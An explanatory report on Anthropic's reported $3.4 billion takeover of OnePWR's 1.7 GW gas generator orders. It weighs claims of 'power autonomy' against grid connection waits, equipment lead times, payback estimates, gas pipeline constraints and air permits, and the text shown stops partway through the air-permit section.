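# Anthropic's $3.4 billion gas generator purchase, power autonomy and its share offering

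## What Anthropic bought and how on-site gas power works

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, agreed in late September 2026 to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired generators for a reported $3.4 billion. The seller was OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas, which had ordered the machines from the manufacturer Caterpillar. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and 1.7 GW is the output of a large power station. Anthropic wants the generators for data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models.

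The Financial Times first reported the deal on 8 November 2026, calling it the biggest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Two days later, Fortune presented it as a way for Anthropic to secure "power autonomy" before a planned public share offering. Whether that description is fair depends first on what Anthropic bought.

### How the deal came about

Until September 2026, OnePWR planned to keep its generating equipment and sell the electricity. The company develops power plants for individual customers, owns and runs them, and sells the output under long-term power purchase agreements. On 3 February, OnePWR Solutions (2026) announced that it had more than 400 MW of equipment in inventory, ready to install, and expected delivery of more than 800 MW over the following 24 months. In a collaboration announced on 2 March, it joined Caterpillar and Vero3, a carbon storage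 developer, in a plan for gas plants that would capture their own carbon dioxide (Power Magazine, *Caterpillar, OnePWR Solutions, Vero3 Collaborate to Support Data Centers*). The first site was to have 500 MW, and OnePWR was to build, own and operate the generating plant (Caterpillar, 2026).

According to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the fullest open account of the Financial Times report, Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR. OnePWR had ordered the generators about two years earlier, which puts the order in late 2024, and needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic then took over the orders and the installation.

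Under a power purchase agreement, OnePWR would have financed the generators, and Anthropic would have repaid it gradually through its electricity bills. Because Anthropic now holds the orders, it must finance the generators itself and bear the risk of late deliveries and construction overruns. It also gets OnePWR's earlier place in the queue for the machines. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026), a Russian trade report, adds that OnePWR had placed the orders before a recent rise in prices.

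Anthropic did not buy OnePWR, and none of OnePWR's staff moved to Anthropic. The accounts are slightly unclear about who will install the generators. Fortune writes that the arrangement includes engineering and construction "capabilities", which might suggest that Anthropic acquired a team. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, describes engineering and construction services, and ServerNews expects OnePWR to help deploy the equipment. "Services" is the better word because no staff moved, and OnePWR or contractors it hires will probably install the machines for a fee. Fortune expects the generators to become available over the next two years, so by about the end of 2028.

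### What is documented and what rests on one source

In late September, before the press coverage, the investment bank Piper Sandler, which had advised OnePWR, published a short notice of the transaction. According to Hong's Fortune article, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026), the notice recorded a $3.4 billion sale of OnePWR's power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI models. Piper Sandler did not identify the buyer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers*, 2026). The seller, the price, the rough date and the type of buyer therefore come from a firm that worked on the deal.

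The buyer's name and the size of the order come from the Financial Times. Stan attributes the 1.7 GW to one person with knowledge of the deal, and notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not confirmed the purchase independently. Articles over the next two days mostly repeated the Financial Times report, directly or through Reuters, so they add little evidence. Anthropic and OnePWR declined to comment to the Financial Times and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg or Fortune. As of early December 2026, neither company is known to have confirmed the purchase.

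The buyer's name is the more certain of the two facts. The sum, seller and month match Piper Sandler's notice, and only a handful of companies fit the description "frontier AI lab". Separately, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic stated in an amended filing of 2 November that it will pay the fuel costs at some planned data centers with on-site gas generation. That disclosure makes a generator purchase more plausible but doesn't prove that Anthropic made this one.

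The 1.7 GW figure is less certain. OnePWR's own figures from February add up to 1.2 GW, 500 MW less. The totals don't necessarily conflict, because OnePWR gave both February figures as minimums and may have had orders it did not advertise, or added some by September. The gap equals the size of the 500 MW site in the plan with Caterpillar and Vero3, though no source connects the two. The 1.7 GW figure is the best available, but it will probably need some revision if Anthropic publishes its own.

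Hong reports that Piper Sandler described the deal as the sale of a "power generation platform," which sounds larger than a transfer of equipment orders. OnePWR most likely sold the assets and contracts that made up its generation business while its owners kept the company itself, but the phrase is too vague to confirm this.

Stan reports that it is not known where the generators will go, which is the largest gap in the information about the purchase. They could go to one campus or several. Anthropic's filing, as Hong quotes it, describes on-site power as feasible only in some jurisdictions because of local rules. The site will therefore greatly affect how Anthropic can use the generators, including what connection to the public grid it keeps.

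### Piston engines or turbines

Gas-fired generators use either a reciprocating engine or a gas turbine. In a reciprocating engine, gas burns in cylinders and drives pistons, much as in a truck engine, and the crankshaft turns a generator. In a gas turbine, hot gas from a burner flows through rows of blades and spins a shaft, much as in a jet engine. Caterpillar makes both and is increasing its output of both, according to *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* (Owens, 2026).

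The coverage is inconsistent about which kind Anthropic bought. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* mentions a turbine in its headline but only "gas-fired generators" in its description of the deal. Hong and Chang both refer to heavy-duty gas generators, which could be either kind. Caterpillar's March announcement with OnePWR doesn't resolve this, because it offers both gas generation equipment and gas turbines without assigning either to the first site.

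Anthropic probably bought reciprocating engines rather than turbines. Caterpillar lists turbines separately from its other generation equipment, and nearly every account of the deal calls the equipment "generators". CCE Online News also reports a similar order by Atlas, a company that builds private power systems, which agreed to take about 1.4 GW of reciprocating generator sets from Caterpillar between 2027 and 2029. This is an inference from word choice and another customer's order, and a list of models from Anthropic or Caterpillar could prove it wrong.

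If the generators are engines, there are hundreds of them. Warren CAT, a Caterpillar dealer, offers gas generator sets of up to 4.5 MW each, and 1.7 GW would take about 380 sets of that size. It would take about 740 sets at 2.3 MW, Caterpillar's rating for one of its gas sets. Caterpillar also has a 10 MW engine, and 170 of those would be enough. But Caterpillar stopped making that engine in 2022 and was only resuming production in August 2026, as Owens reports in *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off* (2026), so OnePWR's orders from around 2024 probably do not include it.

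When one engine out of 380 fails, the fleet loses about a quarter of one percent of its output. Losing a single large turbine removes more output, so the owner has to keep a larger spare. Small engines also start and adjust quickly, which East Kentucky Power Cooperative (EKPC) made part of its case for buying them. EKPC's *PSC Request 6 Supplemental Response*, a submission to the state's utility regulator, includes a 2025 trade article that describes modern reciprocating engines as quick to respond and able to burn several fuels. The drawback of small units is that there are more machines to install and maintain.

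### About $2,000 per kilowatt

The usual way to compare power plants is by cost per kilowatt of capacity. The $3.4 billion price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt if Anthropic got 1.7 GW, or about $2,830 if it got only the 1.2 GW that OnePWR advertised in February.

For comparison, CPS Energy, the utility that serves San Antonio, agreed in 2025 to buy four recently built gas plants around Houston with a combined capacity of 1,632 MW. EnergyCapital's *CPS Energy invests $1.4B in Houston hydrogen-ready power plants* gives the price as $1.387 billion, or about $850 per kilowatt. Anthropic paid well over twice as much per kilowatt, and the manufacturer still had to deliver all or a large part of its equipment, whereas CPS Energy got finished plants.

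Several things could account for the difference, and the published terms do not show how much each contributed. Anthropic's price reportedly covers engineering and construction. It may also cover the balance of plant (the switchgear, piping, cooling and controls around the generators), since OnePWR counted such equipment in its February inventory. The two sets of machines may be of different types. Anthropic may also have paid a premium for early delivery. If OnePWR ordered before prices rose, its place in Caterpillar's queue had gained value by September 2026, and OnePWR would have wanted to be paid for it. Nobody has published how much of the $3.4 billion goes to OnePWR and how much covers what was still owed to Caterpillar.

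The $2,000 probably leaves out land, a pipeline connection, any link to the grid, and batteries. It almost certainly leaves out fuel and maintenance. In an article carried by the BOE Report (2025), the contractor CANUSA EPC put operating costs at half the total cost of on-site generation, and natural gas at 80 percent of operating costs. Fuel alone would then make up about 40 percent of the cost of the electricity over the life of the plant. CANUSA EPC builds such systems, and its figures are averages from its own projects, so they are a rough guide at best, but they do show that the purchase price is well short of the full cost of the power.

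### The meter and what lies behind it

Most large users of electricity buy it from a utility, which delivers it over the public grid and measures it at a meter on the edge of the customer's property. Generating power on the customer's side of that meter is called on-site, or "behind-the-meter", generation. The customer can use this power without waiting for the utility to build new lines.

A site with behind-the-meter generators can be on or off the grid. If it has no working grid connection, it is off-grid and has to cover every breakdown and every peak in demand itself. If it has a connection, it can use both sources. It may also run on generators for a few years until the utility's connection is ready and then keep them as backup, which the industry calls bridge power. Atlas's order from Caterpillar includes engines suited to either permanent on-site use or bridging. People in the industry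 do not always distinguish between behind-the-meter and off-grid power. In OnePWR's February announcement, for example, its chief commercial officer, Antti Ekqvist, spoke of capacity "bypassing the grid altogether through behind-the-meter solutions".

The number of hours the generators run each year matters just as much. GlobalPwr, a vendor of on-site power systems, distinguishes backup generators, which run perhaps 50 to 200 hours a year during outages, from prime power plants, which carry the normal load and may run for 6,000 to 8,760 hours (8,760 is every hour of the year). OnePWR's project with Caterpillar was for prime power, and the reports describe Anthropic's machines as a power supply for its data centers, with no mention of backup. The machines are therefore probably for prime power, though Anthropic has not described its plans. If it ran the 1.7 GW of engines only during outages,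 it would still depend on the grid almost all year.

The 1.7 GW is also presumably the nameplate capacity, the most the generators can produce with all of them at full output. The computers get less than that. Some generators have to be kept as spares or stopped for maintenance, and most reciprocating engines burn fuel most efficiently at 75 to 85 percent of nameplate, according to GlobalPwr. Cooling uses some of the power that reaches the data center, and more is lost in conversion and distribution. The power left for the computers is the IT capacity.

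The 1.7 GW of generators will support much less than 1.7 GW of computing. For comparison, Core Scientific, a data center operator, plans to expand its campus in Muskogee, Oklahoma, with a mix of grid and behind-the-meter power. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on a related sale, puts the planned campus at about 1.5 GW of gross power and about 1.0 GW of leasable power, which the operator can rent to customers. Leasable power is a commercial measure, and its ratio to gross power will vary with climate, design and the number of spares.

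### Fortune's reading

Joshua Hong's article appeared on 10 November under a headline that called the deal the largest of its kind and described its purpose as "to secure AI autonomy ahead of planned IPO". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. According to the article's summary line, Anthropic had "secured power autonomy". Hong does not define the phrase when describing the deal, but its plain meaning is a supply of electricity that does not depend on a utility's grid connection.

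Much of Hong's evidence comes from Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. An S-1 has to set out the material risks to the business, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it, so it is a better guide to a company's position than a press release. These requirements also make its tone gloomy, because lawyers list risks whether or not anyone expects them to occur.

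Hong cites the amended S-1, which lists about $900.9 billion of committed spending on computing and infrastructure, roughly half of it due before 2030. The generators account for less than half of one percent of that total. Hong also describes a strategy that the filing calls Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers that other companies provide. This lets it reserve the buildings early, since they take longest, and delay the larger spending on chips until it knows what it needs. Until now Anthropic has gotten its computing from suppliers including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Nvidia and AMD, and Hong reads Anthropic Direct as a move toward capacity of its own. The generators fit this strategy well because they also take years to obtain, and a company that has them can offer power to a site that has none.

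Hong cites Anthropic's warning that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can take years to procure, from manufacturers with limited capacity and rising prices. This is good evidence that power equipment is scarce and that Anthropic had reason to buy when it could, but weaker evidence of autonomy. The article also reports that the same filing lists reliance on natural gas as a risk, because prices are volatile and Anthropic expects more users to compete for the same gas and pipeline space. The reported terms cover machines and their installation, but not a gas supply, a site or a way of running without the utility. The claim that owning generators makes Anthropic independent of the grid is Fortune's own inference.

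## The case that the generators give Anthropic speed and control

The best argument for Fortune's reading is that the $3.4 billion purchase mainly saves time. A large data center can wait years for a utility to connect it to the grid, and Anthropic earns nothing from computers that have no power. With its own generators, Anthropic can open a site before the connection arrives and choose which site opens first.

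### Anthropic's shortage of computing

In its S-1, Anthropic writes that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (computing capacity) and calls the market for it "intensely competitive" (both quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic warns investors that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own AI products, could serve their own needs first.

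The third-quarter accounts give some idea of what the shortage costs. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed this to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year deals, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Compute and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results* (2026). The quarter's bill was therefore about $9.8 billion, roughly half of it for short-term deals.

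In a single quarter, Anthropic spent more on short-term compute than the reported price of all the generators. It probably underestimated demand, since it would otherwise have reserved more capacity in advance at the lower price.

These figures do not show that Anthropic was short of electricity. It may have been short of chips or finished buildings, and generators help only where a lack of power is delaying a site. The S-1's warning about years-long waits for electrical equipment, which according to Hong also mentions tariffs, does suggest that power is at least one of the constraints.

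The need for power will also grow. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, used Anthropic's announced deals to estimate that its compute would grow from about 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, though the firm concedes that the timing could be imprecise. In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic estimates that the whole US AI sector will need 50 GW or more over the next several years, and argues that the country must build data centers quickly.

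### The wait for the grid and the wait for machines

In April 2026, data centers faced an average wait of four years for grid power, according to an interview with Allison Weis of the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie in *Data centers are finding a surprising way to deploy batteries* (Chediak and Ma, 2026). She described gas generators paired with batteries as a way to get power during that wait.

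The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chips, data centers and their power supply, has published two long studies of on-site gas. One of them, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), explains why the queue for grid connections moves slowly. Engineers have to study whether a large new load would destabilize the network before they connect it, and in some places the network changes so fast that a finished study is already out of date. Developers respond by filing speculative requests with several utilities at once, which lengthens the queue and encourages more such requests. By mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, 68 percent of them made without control of any land. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts every month in late 2025, but just over 1 GW had won approval in the previous year.

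Adding power plants to the grid is slow. Most types take about five years from the connection request to commercial operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data that Pandey and colleagues cite.

A company that generates its own power still has to wait for the machines. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the lead time at 15 to 24 months for reciprocating engines and 12 to 36 months for smaller gas turbines. Turbines have since become much harder to get. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, SemiAnalysis's second study (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), reports that by September 2026 turbine makers had no open delivery slots before 2030. Utilities compete with data centers for turbines but buy far fewer engines, so engine makers can sell more of their output to data centers. Engine makers are also expanding faster than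 turbine makers. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

This affects how much time Anthropic saved, because its generators are probably engines. If Anthropic had ordered new engines in September 2026 and the previous December's lead times still applied, the engines would have arrived between December 2027 and September 2028. Fortune expects OnePWR's generators to become available by about the end of 2028, so the last of them may arrive no sooner than newly ordered ones. The gain is clearer for the first few hundred megawatts, because OnePWR had more than 400 MW ready to install in February. If the sale included that equipment, Anthropic got it more than a year sooner than it could have by ordering new equipment.

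Lead times for engines have probably lengthened since December, which would make the old orders more valuable. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of which were placed in the second quarter of 2026. They do not give a current lead time for engines, so how much time the old orders save is uncertain.

Anthropic had evidently decided that waiting for utilities was too slow at some sites well before it took over OnePWR's orders. Holbrook and colleagues, writing before the purchase became public, report that Anthropic had signed a deal for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, a supplier of small gas engines. They also report that Anthropic's main Texas campus, with Google as financial backstop, would have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. It is not known whether OnePWR's machines are meant for that campus.

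### How delivery slots came to be resold

A manufacturer with a full order book gives each customer a delivery slot, a date by which it will supply a particular machine, and the customer pays a deposit to hold the slot. When the queue was short, a slot had little value because anyone could order a similar machine and get it at about the same time. Once the queue for turbines stretched past 2030, a slot for 2027 or 2028 became worth money to anyone with a site and no generators.

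Some developers had slots to sell because they had placed firm orders for projects that later failed. Others had ordered speculatively, paying deposits without having a data center to supply, and Holbrook and colleagues write that some of them have profited well from rising prices. The seller assigns the contract to the buyer, who takes over what is still owed to the manufacturer and pays the seller a premium for the earlier delivery date. The clearest public example Holbrook and colleagues found was a slot that sold for 16 percent above the fixed price, or 46 percent above once all costs were included. The buyer got delivery within a couple of years instead of about five.

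Anthropic's deal has the same form, since Anthropic took over OnePWR's commitments to Caterpillar. OnePWR developed power plants and already had a project planned with Caterpillar, so it was not obviously a speculator. But like the other sellers, it had orders that it could not afford to complete.

Those premiums are a poor guide to what Anthropic paid because they come from one transaction in the turbine market, where the wait is longest. If they applied to the whole $3.4 billion, they would account for about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion of it, but part of the price covers installation, and engines are easier to get than turbines.

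The cost per kilowatt is a better check. Pandey and colleagues put the full capital cost of reciprocating engines at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt in December 2025. If Anthropic got 1.7 GW, it paid $2,000 per kilowatt, the top of that range, which leaves little room for a premium. That may have been a good price if prices have risen since. If Anthropic got only 1.2 GW, it paid about $2,830 per kilowatt, a premium of 42 to 67 percent. The uncertainty about the size of the order matters more here than anything known about the resale market.

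### What owning the orders adds to a power contract

Anthropic could have gained some of this speed by buying electricity from OnePWR, as it first planned. But OnePWR needed money to complete its purchase of the generators. If OnePWR had missed its payments, Caterpillar could presumably have given the slots to other customers, leaving Anthropic under contract with a power company that had no generators.

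Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a common trap for on-site power developers. Lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer before they lend. The customer wants a credible design and delivery date before it signs. The developer can't offer a date without paying deposits on equipment, and it needs the loan to pay them. At roughly $5 billion for each gigawatt of IT capacity, few developers can use their own money instead.

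Anthropic could afford the generators. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the generators cost less than 3 percent of that. By taking over the orders, it removed OnePWR, the financially weakest party, from the chain. This is the best-supported part of the case for control, because the reporting on the deal describes OnePWR's need for money.

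Ownership also lets Anthropic choose a site after buying the generators. A power contract normally names a delivery site, and the supplier designs the plant and applies for permits for that site. Anthropic can instead assign its generators to whichever campus is ready first, and if a permit or a pipeline delays one project, it can send them to another. Engines suit this approach better than large turbines because smaller engines fit in containers and a company can divide several hundred of them among sites.

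The same freedom gives Anthropic control over timing. Some data center customers sign one contract for the building and another for the power. If either is late, the customer may have to pay for the other while it stands idle. Holbrook and colleagues find this risk in certain projects built for Oracle. Anthropic still has to match buildings to generators, but it can now reschedule its own installation work instead of renegotiating with a power supplier.

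Anthropic gave up the protection of a power supply contract in return for speed and control. VoltaGrid, one of the larger on-site power suppliers, sells electricity under long-term contracts that guarantee capacity and include commitments on how often the power will be available, so its customers have someone to claim against when the generators fail. Anthropic will have to hire an operator or run the plants itself, and it will bear the losses from an outage unless it negotiates similar guarantees. That seems reasonable for a company that cares most about opening sites early, but less so for one that wants the most dependable supply.

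### The payback calculation

The most striking claim for on-site gas is that a power plant can pay for itself in under three weeks. Holbrook and colleagues start from the cost of a plant that can run a data center without the grid, about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. They then estimate that a gigawatt of computers can bring in $100 billion a year from inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. The division is simple:

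$5 billion ÷ $100 billion per year = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

They put the answer at 20 days, which matches the gross profit at the 90 percent margin they mention. If 20 days is right, almost any price for faster power is worth paying. They call it an easy decision to pay twice as much, or accept 30 percent lower efficiency, for a plant that starts sooner.

SemiAnalysis's earlier figure was far lower. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud could earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate, the same plant would pay for itself in five to six months. The two estimates describe different businesses. An AI cloud rents out computers, whereas a developer such as Anthropic uses them to run its own models and sells the results at a much higher price. The higher figure is therefore closer to Anthropic's business, but it applies only to computers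 that serve paying customers all the time.

Anthropic's accounts show second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion annualized. Dividing that by the 2 GW that 22V Research estimates for the start of 2026 gives a rough figure of $23 billion per gigawatt, less than a quarter of the SemiAnalysis figure.

Most of the gap probably comes from research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. If power use was proportional to spending, only about a fifth of Anthropic's capacity, or 0.4 GW, was earning the revenue. That capacity would then have earned about $115 billion per gigawatt a year, so $100 billion is a believable figure for a gigawatt used only to serve customers. But Anthropic also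 needs research to produce the models that customers pay for, so the average across all its computers is the fairer measure.

Revenue also overstates the benefit, because Anthropic must pay for the chips and buildings as well as the power plant. Its compute costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Forlini, or about 48 cents per dollar of revenue. The table shows how the payback time changes with the measure of income. Anthropic had probably added capacity by the second quarter, so the table also includes a case that assumes 4 GW.

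| Measure of yearly income | Per GW | Time to earn $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Inference revenue, Holbrook and colleagues | $100 billion | 18 days |
| AI cloud revenue, Pandey and colleagues | $10–12 billion | 5–6 months |
| Anthropic's revenue, at 2 GW | $23 billion | 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's revenue minus compute costs, at 2 GW | $12 billion | 5 months |
| Anthropic's revenue minus compute costs, at 4 GW | $6 billion | 10 months |
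| Anthropic's operating profit, at 2 GW | $1.9 billion | 2.6 years |

The rows that subtract compute costs are the most useful for judging a delay. Operating profit is too strict a test because it also subtracts salaries and other costs that Anthropic pays whether or not a particular site opens on time. It is also unstable, since by that measure the plant would never have paid for itself at the third quarter's rate. Revenue minus compute costs was about $7.1 billion in that quarter, which gives a payback period of just over eight months at 4 GW.

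These figures are all averages, and new capacity could earn less because Anthropic presumably serves its most valuable customers first. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports, and Anthropic lists lower prices for its services as a risk. Its growth also slowed in the third quarter, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, treats as one of the main findings of the amended filing. If supply caught up with demand, an extra gigawatt might earn very little for a while.

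SemiAnalysis has an interest in the argument because it sells subscriptions to its on-site power data and takes credit for first identifying on-site gas as the AI industry's main answer to power shortages. Most of the September article covers problems with such projects, so it is hardly promotional. Still, the 18-day payback is a best case that the firm has good reason to publicize, and ten months is a safer figure for Anthropic.

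### Why delay costs more than expensive power

Even the ten-month figure supports buying generators. It corresponds to $6 billion a year, or $500 million a month, for each gigawatt. If a grid connection takes the average four years and an on-site plant takes two years to start, the plant gives Anthropic two extra years of operation, worth about $12 billion per gigawatt. Even if the grid connection cost nothing up front, that would cover a $5 billion plant, or one that cost twice as much.

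The comparison favors the grid by assuming cheap connections, which Holbrook and colleagues argue no longer exist on this scale. They say the grid has so little spare capacity that a new gigawatt of demand needs about a gigawatt of new generation somewhere. The comparison also leaves out that on-site electricity often costs much more than grid power, but the difference would have to be several billion dollars a year per gigawatt to change the result.

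This result depends on Anthropic having the chips, buildings and customers by the time the generators start, and on the fuel, permits and pipelines arriving on time. If the generators provided power only a few months sooner, the plant would no longer be worth its extra cost. With a longer head start and everything else in place, delay would still cost more than expensive power, even if revenue were far below SemiAnalysis's estimate.

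That makes the purchase sensible, but it supports the case for speed better than the case for power autonomy. A company that buys generators to avoid a four-year wait for grid power has good reason to take that power when it arrives. Pandey and colleagues describe this kind of bridge power, used until the grid connection is ready, as the basic plan for on-site generation.

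## The case that gas replaces one dependence with others

A data center with its own generators can open before a utility connects it, but its owner still depends on other organizations for gas, an air permit and people who can maintain the machines. Such a site could still have power autonomy in Fortune's sense. But if a company earns its revenue by running computers, lacking a gas pipeline harms it as much as lacking a power line.

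### The gas risks in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's S-1 covers its gas risks in a section titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". According to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), Anthropic worries less about the supply of gas than about getting enough pipeline capacity. The publication serves the Appalachian gas industry, which would profit from new pipelines, so it has a reason to stress that point. But EconoTimes also lists pipeline bottlenecks among the risks in the amended filing of 2 November.

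Anthropic has agreed to pay the fuel costs at some planned sites, an arrangement called a fuel pass-through. A company that builds and runs a gas plant for a customer cannot control the price of gas, so it often charges a set fee for the plant and adds the cost of the fuel. EconoTimes mentions no cap on what Anthropic would pay, so if the price of gas doubled, Anthropic's fuel bill at those sites would presumably double too.

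Anthropic does not tie these terms to OnePWR's machines or to any other generator purchase. The terms probably concern sites where Anthropic buys electricity or leases a building that comes with power, because pass-through implies that another company runs the plant and bills Anthropic. At a site with its own generators, Anthropic would buy the gas itself or pay an operator to buy it. Either way it bears the fuel cost, so owning the machines does not reduce this risk.

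More buyers are also competing for the same gas. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*, a newsletter on AI and energy from 28 October 2026, cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that developers have 110 GW of on-site gas projects underway, up from 20 GW in summer 2025. Foreign demand for US gas is high too, because of the war with Iran and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

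An off-grid site with gas engines depends entirely on gas for its power, while a utility usually has other sources too, such as nuclear plants or wind farms. Grid power still would not protect Anthropic completely from gas prices, since many utilities burn gas and pass the cost on to their customers.

### What 1.7 GW of engines would burn

An existing gas contract gives a way to estimate the fuel bill. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has contracted to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus, which Holbrook and colleagues equate with about 750 MW of the reciprocating engines ordered for that site. That is 200,000 cubic feet a day for each megawatt, so 1.7 GW at full output would need:

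200,000 cubic feet × 1,700 MW = 340 million cubic feet per day

Over a year this comes to about 124 billion cubic feet. Suppliers price gas by heat content, per million British thermal units (Btu). A cubic foot of typical US pipeline gas holds about 1,037 Btu, so the generators would burn about 129 trillion Btu a year, or 129 million pricing units. At these figures, the engines would turn about 39 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, which is plausible for engines of this type.

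Each $1 rise in the gas price per million Btu would add about $129 million a year to fuel costs at full output. Gas prices differ between regions and change daily, so the table uses round prices to show the scale and is not a forecast. It includes a case at 75 percent of full output to allow for spare engines, and it leaves out pipeline charges.

| Gas price per million Btu | Yearly fuel at full output | Yearly fuel at 75 percent | Fuel cost per kilowatt-hour |
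|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $386 million | $290 million | 2.6 cents |
| $4 | $515 million | $386 million | 3.5 cents |
| $5 | $643 million | $483 million | 4.3 cents |
| $8 | $1,030 million | $772 million | 6.9 cents |

At $4, Anthropic's fuel spending would match the reported price of the generators in under seven years. Prices can also swing sharply. In late October 2026, Marcellus Drilling News reported that spot prices in the Northeast and Appalachia had surged by up to 58 percent. A 58 percent rise from $4 would add about $300 million to the bill if it lasted a year. Spot prices in one region are a poor guide to what a large buyer in Texas would pay under a long contract, but they show why Anthropic lists the price as a risk.

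Anthropic could afford these increases. An extra $129 million is about 0.2 percent of its annualized revenue, which is $68 billion based on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. The company could also fix part of the price in advance through supply contracts or financial hedges. The price of gas is therefore a weak argument against owning generators.

Anthropic is right to worry more about pipelines than about prices, because a shortage of gas is much more serious. If a month's delay costs about $500 million for each gigawatt of computing, as the earlier estimate from Anthropic's accounts suggests, then leaving one gigawatt idle for a month would cost about as much as a year's fuel for all 1.7 GW of generators with gas at $4.

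### Getting the gas to the site

A data center needs more than a nearby pipeline. Holbrook and colleagues distinguish between firm contracts, which reserve space in the pipe up to a daily maximum, and interruptible service, which the pipeline company can cut when the pipe is full. A firm contract also names the points where gas enters and leaves the system, and may set a minimum pressure. A data center's reliable supply therefore depends on how much firm gas can reach its own meter.

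This limits one of the main advantages of owning generators, which is that Anthropic can send them to whichever campus is ready first. The pipelines that supply their gas can't be moved. A campus that expected 500 MW of engines and received 1,000 MW would need twice the gas, and the pipeline company might not be able to supply it.

Energy Transfer is building a 36-inch pipeline in Louisiana that can carry a billion cubic feet of gas a day, and Anthropic's generators would use about a third of that amount. If developers built all 110 GW in Cleanview's estimate with similar engines, they would need about 22 such pipelines. They will probably build much less, because many announced projects have no customer or financing, but even a quarter of the total would strain pipeline routes that are already busy.

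Developers usually secure pipeline space with a firm contract, and signing early gives them a claim to it before others arrive. Building in Texas also helps, because a pipeline that stays within the state needs approval from only one state agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, along with federal permits for water crossings and the agreement of landowners. Some data center developers there now build their own pipelines. One has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, less than 4 percent of the reported price of Anthropic's generators. But the owner of a purely private line can't force landowners to sell access, so one refusal can force it to reroute the line.

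Pipelines can take longer in other states. The Louisiana line is only 13.2 miles long and needs no compressor stations, yet Holbrook and colleagues put the time from its federal application to its first delivery at 19 months. Specialist suppliers can truck in compressed gas until a site's pipeline is ready. That could start a first group of engines, but trucks are unlikely to deliver 340 million cubic feet a day.

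A completed pipeline can also fail, so an off-grid site with only one has a single point of failure, like a factory with one power line. The owner can add a second pipeline, store liquefied gas or buy engines that also burn another fuel. All of these cost extra, and the reported terms of the OnePWR deal include none of them.

### Air permits

Gas engines and turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and carbon monoxide. In the United States, a plant that emits more than small amounts of either needs an air permit, usually from the state. Regulators start from the plant's potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. The owner's plans matter only if the owner accepts an enforceable limit on hours, fuel or emissions.

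Holbrook and colleagues describe two federal thresholds for the kinds of gas plant that most data centers use:

- At 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, the plant must go through a full review as a major source. The owner has to install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air, usually supply a year of monitoring data and allow at least 30 days for public comment.
- At 100 tons a year, the plant also needs a federal operating permit, known as a Title V permit. This sets no new emission limits but adds monitoring, reporting and fees, and gives the public a chance to petition against it.

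The limits are stricter where the air already fails a federal standard. In areas that fail the ozone standard, the threshold for a full review falls to between 10 and 100 tons of NOx, depending on how bad the ozone is. It is 25 tons in Dallas and Houston, 50 in Chicago and Las Vegas, and 100 in Phoenix and Northern Virginia. The owner of a plant above the threshold must meet the lowest achievable emission rate and pay for cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons at other sources in the area for each ton the new plant emits.

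A large engine plant reaches these thresholds easily, even with good controls. Holbrook and colleagues use an example rate of 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million grams, or about 241 US tons a year

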